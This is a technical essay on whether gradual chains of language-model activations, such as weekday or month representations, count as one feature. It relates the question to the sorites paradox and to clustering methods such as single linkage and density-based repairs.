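# When a Gradual Chain of Language-Model Activations Is One Feature: Days, Months, Numbers and Positions

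## Gradual chains, the sorites argument and language-model features

A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, and the lists for the days of the week form a chain. Monday's list resembles Tuesday's, and Tuesday's resembles Wednesday's, but after subtracting what all seven days have in common, Monday's and Thursday's point in nearly opposite directions. Researchers have found comparable patterns for months, years, numbers and positions in a text. Anyone who groups such lists by similarity has to decide whether a chain is one variable that takes different values or several concepts with small steps between them. This problem resembles an old philosophical one, the sorites paradox, in which a series of steps that seem harmless leads to an absurd conclusion.

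Such a list is called an activation. It is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The activations in the weekday experiments mostly come from the residual stream.

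A feature is a variable that the model represents in its activations. Much research on the insides of neural networks has treated features as either present in a text or absent from it. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give the Eiffel Tower and floppy ears as stock examples. On that view, Monday and Tuesday would be two features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, instead define a feature as a function that assigns each input on which the feature is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions, so a single feature can have many values. Usage is still unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply the word to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in activations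 or manipulate by changing those activations.

This section uses two measures of similarity, cosine similarity and distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Distance is the length of the straight line between the two vectors, treated as points.

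For each day of the week, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over many sentences that mention that day. In the plane that separates the days, neighbouring averages were between 44.33° and 59.81° apart, measured from the centre of the ring they form. Seven equal steps would be 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4° each, and the following values use that rounded figure.

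| Pair | Angle | Cosine | Distance (ring radius = 1) | Cosine with a shared part added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Monday and Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 1.95 | 0.81 |

The last column shows how cosines between raw activations can mislead. All seven vectors also share a part that doesn't depend on the day. Suppose this part is at right angles to the ring and three times as long as the ring's radius (an invented figure). Each cosine then becomes (9 + cos θ) / 10, where θ is the angle in the table, so even Monday and Thursday have a high cosine. Engels and colleagues did find an "intensity" direction outside the plane of the weekday circle. "Nearly opposite" therefore describes the days' positions around their common centre. Distances are unaffected by the shared part, because it cancels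 when one vector is subtracted from another.

### The heap and the three weights

Historians usually credit the sorites to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the name comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the simplest version as a run of conditionals:

1. One grain of wheat is not a heap.
2. If one grain is not a heap, then two grains are not.
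3. If two grains are not a heap, then three are not, and so on up to a million.
4. Therefore a million grains are not a heap.

Each step uses only the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

Three conditions make such an argument possible. The items must lie in a series along some dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighbours in the series must look the same or almost the same. And the word must apply to the first item but not to the last (in the version above, the phrase is "not a heap"). The argument relies on the premise that such small differences never change whether the word applies, so if it applies to one item, it also applies to its neighbour.

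Most philosophers who think the paradox has a solution reject that premise, though they disagree about how it fails. Epistemicists hold that one of the conditionals is false but that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making "heap" precise. Each way has a cut-off somewhere, so the general premise is false, but no single conditional is false on all of them. Many degree theorists hold that each conditional is very slightly less than fully true, and that these small shortfalls add up over a million steps. Michael Dummett thought that words such as "red", which we apply by looking, are incoherent if their use follows a relation of looking the same that can hold between neighbours in a series but fail between its ends.

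Poincaré gave a classic illustration of the relation Dummett had in mind. In *Science and Hypothesis*, he described experiments in which people holding small weights could not tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, but could easily tell 10 from 12. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. On this evidence, "feels the same as" is not transitive, although equality is.

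Some philosophers dispute this for appearances. *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) argues that looking the same is transitive, because otherwise we would have to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* replies that a modified kind of non-transitivity survives even when we allow for how context changes the way things look. This dispute about perception does not extend to activations, because their similarity is a number we can compute, and the table above contains a case where it is not transitive.

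### Which step fails in grouping

The weekday version of the argument would go like this. Tuesday resembles Monday. If a day resembles Monday, so does the day after it. Therefore Thursday resembles Monday.

If "resembles" means having a cosine of at least 0.5 in the plane of the ring, Tuesday resembles Monday, at 0.62, but Wednesday does not, at −0.22. The second premise therefore fails on its first use. With a looser threshold of −0.3, Wednesday passes and Thursday fails, at −0.90. The researcher chooses the threshold, and that choice fixes exactly where the break falls, whereas most theorists of heaps would not claim that a heap has such an exact boundary.

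A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because a chain with enough links can still connect any two directions. If each link spans an angle of at most θ, the ends of a chain of *n* links are only guaranteed to be within *n* × θ of each other. A cosine threshold of 0.9 allows 25.8° per link, so seven links are enough to reach the opposite direction. A threshold of 0.99 allows 8.1° per link, so it takes 23.

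Many grouping methods avoid the faulty premise. They put two items in one group whenever a series of similar neighbours connects them, which is called chaining. Single linkage, a standard clustering rule, works this way. Monday and Thursday can share a group without resembling each other, because the method requires only a path between them. Being connected by a path is transitive, since two paths that share an end make a longer path. Poincaré used the same idea to define a physical continuum as a system in which one can pass from any element to any other through neighbours that nobody can tell apart. His 10-gram and 12-gram weights belong to one continuum even though they are different weights.

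If there is a mistake, it comes after the grouping, when a researcher names the group and assumes that every member shares the meaning of that name. The method connects the members by a path, but nothing in it supports the conclusion that they are the same.

### Same concept, or values of one feature

A gradual chain may show that its ends are values of the same feature, but it never shows that they are the same concept. For example, five degrees and thirty-five degrees are different temperatures, but both are values of the feature temperature.

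Modell and colleagues express this idea mathematically by treating a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The set may contain a single value, several separate values or a continuous range. For the days of the week, the natural distance is the number of steps between them, counted the shorter way around the week, so Monday is three steps from Thursday and one from Sunday.

On this view, the cosine of −0.90 between Monday and Thursday is not evidence against a single weekday feature. A model that has to tell Monday from Thursday needs different activations for them, and values far apart on a scale can reasonably lie far apart in activation space. The low cosine does rule out treating the two activations as interchangeable.

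The pattern of similarities within a group can show whether its members are ordered, which membership alone does not. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) contrasts weekdays with kitchen utensils. Its theory concerns the vectors a model uses to score possible next words, not activations. For *fork*, *knife*, *plate*, *cup* and *glass*, it predicts that every pair is about equally similar. For weekdays, it predicts that similarity depends on the number of days between two names, wrapping round from Sunday to Monday. The utensils would form a group with no order and no chain, so it would be odd to call them values of one scale. Weekdays do have an order, and a claim about that order can be right or wrong.

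### Three verdicts on a chain

The first verdict is that the chain is one continuous feature. Temperature is an everyday example. Air warming from 10 to 30 degrees passes through 17.3 degrees, which is as real a temperature as either end. Similarly, intermediate positions along a language model's chain have to occur when the model reads real text, and they have to represent intermediate values for the model. If the feature is continuous and the model maps nearby values to nearby activations, a dense enough sample must form a chain. Finding no chain in such a sample would therefore be strong evidence against this verdict, but finding one is much weaker evidence for it, because a chain can also appear under the other two verdicts.

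The second verdict is one feature with ordered discrete values. The days of the week are an example, since Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday but no day comes between Monday and Tuesday. Overlap between neighbours does not show whether a scale is discrete or continuous. Poincaré noted that, for his weights, a small number of separate terms between the known ones would be enough to account for the observations so far. A researcher can mistake discrete activations for continuous ones, because they can always draw a smooth curve through seven average points, whether or not the model ever produces activations between them.

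Researchers disagree about which of these two verdicts fits weekdays, partly because time runs continuously from Monday into Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that the seven days cluster at separate points with nothing between them, but also that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards the next day, which they took as a sign of continuity. Gupta and colleagues reproduced similar shifts but still concluded that the days behave like seven discrete states.

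The third verdict is that the chain has joined distinct concepts. The word *bank* means a business in "the bank approved the loan" and the side of a river in "the bank was steep and muddy", but it could mean either in "we met by the bank". If the activation for the unclear sentence resembles those for both clear ones, a grouping method that follows links will put all three together, even though a lender and a riverside are not higher and lower values of the same thing. The sentences could also be placed on a scale from certainly money to certainly river, and a model may well represent such a scale. Its values would be degrees of confidence about what the writer meant, so a researcher who interpreted it as a scale of banks would misidentify the feature.

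How often this happens probably depends on how much context the vectors reflect. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a small example involving the months. Static word embeddings, an older technique, give each word one vector regardless of the sentence around it, so the verb *may*, which expresses permission or possibility, disturbs the vector for the month. A method that follows links could in principle move from *April* through *May* to *might*. This disturbance does not appear in the language model, because the surrounding words distinguish the month from the verb. Context helps less in a sentence like "we met by the bank", where the surrounding words leave the sense open.

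## Deciding what "one feature" would mean

All three verdicts depend on what "feature" means, and researchers' definitions give different answers even for simple cases such as breeds of dog or places on a map. Engels and colleagues start from a very permissive definition, which treats a feature as a function. One of their examples maps each whole-number token to its value, so a feature can have gaps between its values. But the same definition would also allow a text's language and length to be paired as one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore add a test for whether a candidate can be split into smaller features.

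### Features that do not split

Take a candidate feature f with two or more dimensions. Rotate its axes, shift its origin, and divide the new coordinates into two groups, a and b. Let p(a, b) be their joint distribution over the inputs on which the feature is active. The candidate is reducible if some rotation and shift give p either of these forms:

- p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The feature is then separable, because knowing a says nothing about b. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
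- p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The feature is then a mixture. The symbol δ(b) stands for a distribution with all its weight at b = 0, and the last p covers the remaining inputs. A share w of the inputs has b exactly zero, the rest lie elsewhere, and no input belongs to both parts. The example here is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

If no rotation and shift can split a feature, it is irreducible. A one-dimensional feature cannot be split. The test therefore shows whether a feature needs several dimensions together, but not whether its values change gradually from one to the next.

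Noisy activations rarely fit either form exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature is nearly separable. For two-dimensional features they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and compute I from the counts.

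The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, the direction v and the number c define a line. If v has length 1, |v · f + c| is the distance of a point from that line. E is the average over inputs, so the square root gives a typical distance from the line. P is the share of inputs that satisfy the inequality, and ε is a small fraction that the researcher chooses, 0.1 in their experiments. The index is therefore the largest share of inputs that fits inside a band extending a tenth of the typical distance on either side of the line. A high index suggests a mixture.

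Neither score has a natural cut-off. In tests on synthetic data, the best band contained 64% of a feature that Engels and colleagues call a likely mixture and 18% of one they call an unlikely mixture. They also ranked 1,000 candidate groups from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by S × (1 − M_ε). The weekday group ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

### Seven points against a filled circle

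Two ideal cases show how these tests handle gaps. The figures are new calculations using formulas from Engels and colleagues.

Suppose the seven days are equally common and lie at exact, evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and let b be an input's distance from the line through Monday and Tuesday. Two-sevenths of inputs have b = 0 and the rest do not, so the strict mixture condition holds with w = 2/7. Under a literal reading of that condition, the best-known example of an irreducible feature is therefore reducible. This problem does not arise when inputs are spread continuously and evenly around the circle, because a line crosses the circle in at most two points, and those points have zero probability.

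For a line at distance t from the centre, the average squared distance is 0.5 + t² in both cases, so the softened index with ε = 0.1 uses a band that extends 0.1 × √(0.5 + t²) to either side of the line. A band must be at least 0.38 wide to hold three of the seven points, but no band that touches the circle is wider than about 0.27. The index for seven points is therefore still 2/7, or about 0.29.

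For the filled circle, the best band lies at the edge, where the circumference runs almost parallel to it. The band's outer side touches the circle when t + 0.1 × √(0.5 + t²) = 1, which gives t = 0.887 and a half-width of 0.113. The band then contains every point more than 0.773 from the centre in that direction. Since arccos(0.773) is about 39.4°, these points form an arc of 78.7° out of 360°, or 0.22 of the circle.

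| ε | Seven exact points | Evenly filled circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

A smaller ε separates the two cases cleanly only because the seven points are exact. Suppose each day's activations scatter around its point with a standard deviation of a tenth of the radius in every direction. Neighbouring days are still 0.87 apart, so the clusters hardly overlap, yet the index at ε = 0.1 drops to about 0.21, just below the score of the thin filled circle. A filled ring with the same scatter scores about 0.16. A researcher who measures 0.21 without knowing the scatter can't tell which arrangement produced it. With any scatter, the index also goes to zero as ε shrinks, whether or not there are gaps.

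The separability index doesn't help either. For seven exact points, its lowest value is about 1.95 bits, far from zero. On a thin filled circle, the horizontal position determines the vertical position except for its sign, so the two coordinates are also strongly dependent.

Both indices are also computed without the labels. Swapping Monday and Thursday in every activation would change neither score, and seven unrelated words on a ring would score as well as the days of the week. The tests therefore can't establish calendar order or rule out a chain of distinct concepts. Engels and colleagues say that their definition does not require continuity, though filling the gaps would lower the mixture index and make them more inclined to see a continuous quantity.

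They also describe the tests as purely statistical. In an appendix they consider an alternative that changes activations. It looks for the smallest subspace where replacing that part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. They preferred the statistical version because the alternative requires a chosen set of prompts and so can't search a model without guidance. That is a sensible reason when looking for unknown features, but it matters much less to someone who already has a chain of weekdays and wants to know what it is.

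### A feature as a space of values

Modell and colleagues start with the set of values and the distance d between them, then add a map φ from each value to a direction in activation space. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that φ is continuous and one-to-one, so small changes in value produce small changes in direction and different values get different directions. If the set is also closed and bounded, the activations have the same topology as the values. Values on an interval give an unbroken curve, values on a circle give a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

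This account and the irreducibility test can give different answers. Modell and colleagues can count a set of dog breeds as one feature, with a tree-shaped distance that puts terriers near other terriers. If the model gives each breed its own axis, Engels and colleagues would split the same breeds into features that never occur together. Similarly, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats location within the United States as a single concept with two dimensions, whereas Engels and colleagues doubt that latitude and longitude belong to one feature if they vary independently. A researcher therefore can't tell from activations alone whether separate values make up one feature, because the answer depends partly on the definition chosen.

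The word "continuous" here describes the map, and every map from a finite set of values is continuous in the mathematical sense. If "nearby" means less than one day apart, no weekday has a neighbour to check. Seven weekdays with seven different directions therefore satisfy the hypothesis automatically, and confirming it for them gives no evidence about the space between Monday and Tuesday.

A second hypothesis connects the distance between values to cosine similarity. For values z and z′ that are close together,

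cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g is a smooth function that falls as its argument rises from zero. The two hypotheses together determine the lengths of paths. The vectors φ(z) have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos(φ(z), φ(z′)). For a small step, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0) d², where g′(0) is the negative slope of g at zero. The step in activation space is then approximately √(−2g′(0)) times the step in value. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

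length of the path in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path through the values

The weekday ring with its invented shared part, from the table of cosines above, shows why this is useful. The cosine there was (9 + cos θ) / 10, which is about 1 − θ²/20 for small angles, so g′(0) = −1/20 and the factor is √0.1, or about 0.32. The shared part shrinks every path by this same factor, so the proportions between paths don't change. Measuring along the path also corrects for curvature. Monday is three times as far from Thursday as from Tuesday along the ring, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line (1.95 against 0.87).

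However, the theorem requires a continuous path, and a set of seven separate values contains no such path from Monday to Tuesday. Anyone who measures distance along a curve drawn through the days is already assuming that there are values between them.

The definition also allows a researcher to measure the curve first and then define the distance between values as length along it. Any smooth curve would then fit perfectly, including one that runs from the lender sense of "bank" to the riverside sense through the ambiguous "we met by the bank". We therefore learn something about a model from a good fit only when the values and their distances come from a source other than the curve, such as a calendar or a thermometer.

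In Modell and colleagues' test on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the match between path lengths and distances depended on the scale used for the years. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the path lengths did not match the number of years between them. The team then tried log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation between path lengths and distances reached 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910 (ln(30/20) = 0.41 against ln(119/109) = 0.09). This may well be how the model spaces out the years, but the team chose the scale after a simpler one had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the finding about order does not depend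 on this choice.

### Several curves in one activation

An activation for "Monday" in a sentence about a cold morning in 1987 presumably contains more than the day. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write such an activation as a sum, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over the i in S

Here x is the activation, and each i stands for one representation manifold, such as the weekday curve. m_i is a point on that manifold, and f_i maps the manifold into the full activation space. S is the set of manifolds that the input uses, a small fraction of the total. If each manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the older view in which every concept has one direction and varies only in strength. Modell's 2026 version has the same form, with an extra term for whatever else the text means.

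Because an activation is a sum of terms, the similarity between two activations depends on all of them. Two sentences about Monday can have dissimilar activations because one is about weather and the other about banking, and a Monday activation can resemble a Thursday one because both come from news reports. A researcher therefore has to isolate the weekday term before using similarity to group the days. The centre of that term is still arbitrary, since adding a constant vector to it and subtracting the same vector from another term leaves x unchanged, so Modell sets the term's average to zero.

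The formula also predicts that changing Monday to Tuesday will move the activation by the same vector in every sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that this roughly holds for weekdays, since the preceding text mostly shifts the activations for all seven days together.

The formula assumes smooth manifolds, so it can't show whether a chain is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a case in which they can prove things, and don't claim that networks really work this way. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional structures that activations seem to lie on, and take the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption. Other researchers use a separate name for arrangements with gaps. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) lists "cluster" among its kinds of geometry, meaning a subspace that holds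 discrete groups without linear structure.

### The continuous manifold assumption

When a researcher draws a smooth curve through a few average points, the drawing method determines the curve's shape between them. Gupta and colleagues use "continuous manifold assumption" for the further claim that points throughout the curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept. Like the first verdict, this assumption requires intermediate activations to occur naturally. They also ask for evidence that these activations affect the model's later behaviour as intermediate values of the concept would.

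Either kind of evidence can be present without the other. A model's output might change smoothly as a researcher moves an activation from Monday to Tuesday, even if no text produces activations between the two. Or text might produce activations between them for reasons unrelated to the day, and the difference might not affect later layers.

"Intermediate value" is also less clear for days than for temperatures. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for midnight or for uncertainty about which day the writer meant. Both would be meaningful, but only midnight lies between the days in time. The same kind of uncertainty could arise between Monday and Friday. As with the two senses of *bank*, uncertain cases in the gap would support a scale of confidence, not a scale of time. Gupta and colleagues tested both readings, and a researcher has to say in advance which one an experiment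 is about.

### What each verdict commits a researcher to

Anyone who calls a chain one continuous feature has to specify its range of values and how to measure distance between them. For temperature, the claim can be tested on values that weren't used to draw the curve. If the curve is drawn using only 10, 20 and 30 degrees, activations for sentences about 17.3 degrees should lie at the predicted coordinate, and moving another activation there should make the model act as if it had read 17.3. If the activations for 17.3 kept falling at 10 or 20 instead, that would be strong evidence against a continuous feature. Whole-number values don't by themselves rule one out. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a model represents the number of characters in a line on a continuous manifold.

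The case for one feature with ordered discrete values rests on two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the gaps between values have no meaning. Tight clusters in ordinary text support this, and so do inputs chosen to fall between the values if their activations still land in a cluster, although another kind of input might fill the gap. The second is that the order is real. There is some evidence for this if the similarity between activations follows the calendar without any adjustment after the fact, but a model could learn that pattern from its training text and never use it. Better evidence would be a calculation such as "two days after Monday" that changes correctly when a researcher moves the activation from one day's position to another's. Without any evidence of order, the seven days would be treated as an unordered set, like the kitchen utensils.

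To say that the chain joins distinct concepts is to deny that any independently chosen scale runs through the whole group. Failing to find such a scale isn't enough to show this, because features such as emotions may have no obvious distance to start from, as Modell and colleagues point out. One kind of positive evidence would be a chain that depends on a few ambiguous inputs, like "we met by the bank", and breaks when the researcher removes them. Another would be two parts of the group that vary independently when both are present, which is the separable case. A third would be later layers that use the two ends for unrelated purposes, such as predicting words about loans from one end and words about water from the other, with no quantity that both sets of predictions track.

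## Grouping activations by linking near neighbours

Testing these verdicts requires a group, which the usual methods build by merging smaller ones. Each item starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains or the closest two are farther apart than a chosen threshold. The items can be single activations, centroids (each the average activation for one value, such as Monday), or the directions in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions.

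The distance between two groups needs a definition of its own. Martínez-Pérez (2012), in *A Density-Sensitive Hierarchical Clustering Method*, gives the three standard ones, where a is any member of group A and b any member of group B:

- Single linkage takes the closest pair: min d(a, b).
- Complete linkage takes the farthest pair: max d(a, b).
- Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs: Σ d(a, b) / (|A| |B|).

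### Single linkage as a graph

A shorter way to find the groups that single linkage leaves when it stops at a threshold t is to draw a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that are at most t apart. The groups are exactly the connected components of this graph. A connected component is a set of items in which a path of lines joins every pair and no line leads out of the set.

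This holds because single linkage merges two groups only when a member of one lies within t of a member of the other. After each merge, every member of the new group can therefore still reach every other along the lines. Conversely, if a line runs between items in two different groups, those groups are at most t apart, so the algorithm has not finished merging.

Two items first share a group when the threshold reaches the length of the longest link on the path between them. If there are several paths, the one whose longest link is shortest sets the threshold. Monday and Thursday join at the same threshold as Monday and Tuesday, so the groups don't show how far apart two days are.

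The grouping doesn't preserve the ring either. Soille and Najman (2012) explain in *On morphological hierarchical representations for image processing and spatial data clustering* that single linkage is closely related to the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items without forming a loop. Seven days need six links. A seventh link would close the ring, but it would join two days already in the same group, so the groups would not change. A ring of seven days and an open row of seven days with the same spacing therefore produce the same groups at every threshold.

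### Seven days on a circle

We assume the seven centroids form the same evenly spaced ring as before, with radius 1. The distances between days one, two and three steps apart are then 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95.

| Rule | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.6 | All seven join at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one group | one group | 0.87 |
| Average | three pairs and a single day | a group of four and a group of three | 1.64 |
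| Complete | three pairs and a single day | a group of three and two pairs | 1.95 |

All seven neighbouring pairs tie for the first merge. Suppose the program merges Monday with Tuesday, then Wednesday with Thursday, then Friday with Saturday, leaving Sunday alone. Under complete linkage, Sunday is 1.56 from the pair on either side, because the far member of each pair is two steps away. Sunday joins one of these pairs, again by an arbitrary choice. Any further merge would put days three steps apart in the same group, so it happens only at a distance of 1.95.

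Average linkage starts with the same pairs. Sunday's average distance to either neighbouring pair is (0.87 + 1.56) / 2 = 1.22, so it can join either one, say Monday and Tuesday. The other two pairs are 1.49 apart on average, so they merge next. That leaves Sunday to Tuesday in one group and Wednesday to Saturday in the other.

This result is arbitrary. A different first merge would rotate the cuts, so whenever average or complete linkage splits the week, there are seven equally good answers. Soille and Najman note that complete linkage often has to break ties at random or by the order of the data. A program can avoid this by making all tied merges at once, a version that Martínez-Pérez takes from Carlsson and Mémoli. All three rules would then return the whole week at 0.87, but only because the days are exactly evenly spaced.

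In practice, the weekdays are unevenly spaced. The angles that Gupta and colleagues measured between neighbouring days correspond to links of 0.75 to 1.00 on a circle of radius 1. With no exact ties to merge together, small differences in measurement determine where average and complete linkage cut the week. According to Martínez-Pérez, both rules are extremely unstable, meaning that slightly different data can produce a very different tree. Single linkage is less sensitive to such differences because a ring has to break in two places before it splits, so the days form one group as soon as the threshold reaches the second-longest link.

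Complete linkage splits a circle because it requires compact groups, with none wider than the threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, a piece of an evenly filled circle can span at most 106°, so covering the circle takes at least four pieces, and the first cut can go anywhere. Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, uses Kendall's word "dissection" for dividing a collection whose parts are not separated, and reserves "classification" for groups that are distant from each other. "All collections of entities can be dissected: not all can be classified," he writes. He quotes a comparison with villages, in which two clusters of buildings with empty land between them are plainly two villages, but the boundary is artificial where one village has grown into the next. A boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday is artificial in the same way, because it could just as well have fallen between Thursday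 and Friday.

### What "chaining effect" refers to

Single linkage avoids these cuts because it chains, yet textbooks usually list chaining as its main defect. Part of the disagreement arises because "chaining" has several meanings. Williams, Lambert and Lance, whose definition later writers adopted, used it for the tendency of a group to grow by absorbing single items and small groups instead of merging with groups of its own size. Martínez-Pérez is more concerned with two groups that merge because a member of one lies close to a member of the other, even though their dense cores are far apart. He also includes cases where a trail of isolated items connects two large groups, which he considers closer to what Wishart meant by "chaining effects" in the title of his 1969 paper.

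Soille and Najman find the term "chaining" somewhat misleading. Following Jardine and Sibson, they call chaining "the very principle of single-linkage", though they agree that the method is sensitive to intermediate items between two clearly separate populations. *Hausdorff clustering* (Basalto, Bellotti and colleagues, 2008) shows that single linkage separates concentric rings very well because it chains neighbouring points together. Complete linkage fails on the rings because two opposite points on one ring can be farther apart than two points on different rings. A search for circular features therefore needs a method that can link points all the way around a ring.

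Martínez-Pérez reports that Carlsson and Mémoli proved that single linkage is the only hierarchical method that meets three basic conditions, and that it is stable when the data change slightly. These results make it a dependable way to find paths, but they don't establish whether a path joins values of one feature.

### A bridge with the same links

If neighbouring days on a true circle are one unit apart, days two steps apart are separated by 1.80 units and days three steps apart by 2.25. A false chain could join two dense clusters of 20 activations each. Each cluster would be 0.2 units across, and their facing edges would be five units apart. Four single activations would lie in a straight line between them, at one, two, three and four units from the edge of the first cluster. The clusters might come from the two senses of *bank*, and the four single activations from ambiguous sentences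 such as "we met by the bank".

With a threshold of 1.2 units, single linkage returns one group for the days and one group for the bridged pair, because the longest link it needs in each case is one unit. Someone who saw only the links could not tell the week from the two senses of *bank*.

Basalto and colleagues trace the problem to single linkage's measure of distance between groups, which breaks the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Here the two clusters are five units apart, but the bridge, taken as a group, is only one unit from each of them, so the detour through the bridge is only two units long.

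Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would separate the two clusters, because the links inside them are much shorter than those of the bridge, but it would also split the week into seven single days. Lowering the threshold also fails when the clusters are no tighter than the bridge, as in a small grey-scale image given by Soille and Najman. One region has brightness levels 0 and 1, another has levels 7 and 8, and a ramp between them rises one level at a time. Neighbouring pixels inside the regions also differ by one level, so a threshold of one level joins the whole image, and any lower threshold leaves every pixel on its own.

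More data can make a false chain more likely, even when the model stays the same. Suppose one *bank* sentence in a thousand is ambiguous (an invented rate), and the activations for these sentences spread evenly across the five-unit gap. At a threshold of 1.2, crossing the gap takes at least four of them. A sample of 1,000 sentences will probably contain about one, and single linkage will return two groups. A sample of 100,000 will contain about a hundred, with an average spacing of 0.05 units, and single linkage will return one group.

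### Repairs and what they assume

Any repair has to go beyond the links and assume something about what a group looks like. Kapp-Joswig and Keller (2022), in *Clustering*, argue that every clustering method imposes a structure that reflects its design, and that its output is a kind of hypothesis about the data. The table shows the results of several methods on three arrangements: the seven day centroids, a circle of the same size with 44 evenly spaced activations, and the bridged pair, which also has 44 activations. The threshold is 1.2 units throughout.

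| Method | Seven centroids | Circle of 44 | Bridged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | one group | one group | one group |
| Links only through items with three or more near neighbours | seven single days | one group | two groups, two points left over |
| Single linkage that takes group size into account, SL*(1) | one group | one group | two groups, four points left over |
| Overlapping groups | seven pairs in a loop | 44 groups of eight in a loop | five groups in a row |
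| Fewest removals that split the group | 2 | 14 | 1 |

Density methods do not link items through sparse areas. A well-known example is DBSCAN, by Ester, Kriegel, Sander and Xu, which counts how many items lie within a fixed distance of each item and builds groups only through those with enough neighbours. Soille and Najman handle the ramp in their image similarly, by letting a path pass only through pixels that have a minimum number of close neighbours. With a minimum of three, they recover the cores of both regions.

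On the bridged pair, the two middle points have only two near neighbours each, so the rule no longer links the two clusters. The two outer points of the bridge stay with the clusters beside them. On the circle of 44 activations, each activation has 14 near neighbours, so the circle stays in one group. But the seven day centroids have exactly two near neighbours each, so the same rule doesn't group them as a week. Counting near neighbours makes sense for raw activations, but it assumes many samples of each real value, and there is only one per day when a researcher has averaged each day into a single point.

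The result still depends on the distance threshold, however many samples there are. Engels and colleagues found weekday activations in seven separate clusters, so a threshold smaller than the gaps between those clusters produces seven dense groups.

Martínez-Pérez's own method, SL(α), is single linkage with an extra condition on each merge. The condition uses sets of items that are all within the current threshold of each other, and a set's dimension is one less than its size. Two groups merge only if α times the dimension of the largest such set with members in both groups is at least as large as the smaller of two numbers, the dimension of the largest set inside the first group and that of the largest set inside the second. For example, suppose two clusters of 20 mutually close items are linked by only one pair. The pair has dimension 1 and each cluster has dimension 19, so with α = 1 the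 clusters stay separate.

This condition doesn't stop our bridge from joining the two clusters. A single point has dimension 0 and always meets the condition, so the first cluster absorbs the bridge points and, through them, the second cluster. A modified version, SL*(α), therefore also compares sizes. Among the groups that would merge, it counts a group as big if α times its size is at least the size of the largest group. Small groups that connect two separate sets of big groups join neither set.

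With α = 1, the two clusters count as big and the four bridge points as small, so the clusters stay apart until the threshold passes five units. The seven centroids are the same size, so they all count as big and the ring closes as before. SL*(1) gives the answer we wanted in all three arrangements. However, Martínez-Pérez proves his results for idealised sets of points and does not test the methods on real data. He suggests that isolated points between large groups may be noise, but for activations that is often what is in dispute.

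In *Hierarchical Overlapping Clustering of Network Data Using Cut Metrics*, Gama, Segarra and Ribeiro (2016) allow an item to belong to several groups. As with Poincaré's weights, closeness need not be transitive. A group is a set of items that are all close to each other, where no other item is close to all of them. One of their examples is a dumbbell, two clouds of points joined by a narrow handle, where it is unclear whether the whole handle should be a separate group or its ends should belong to the clouds.

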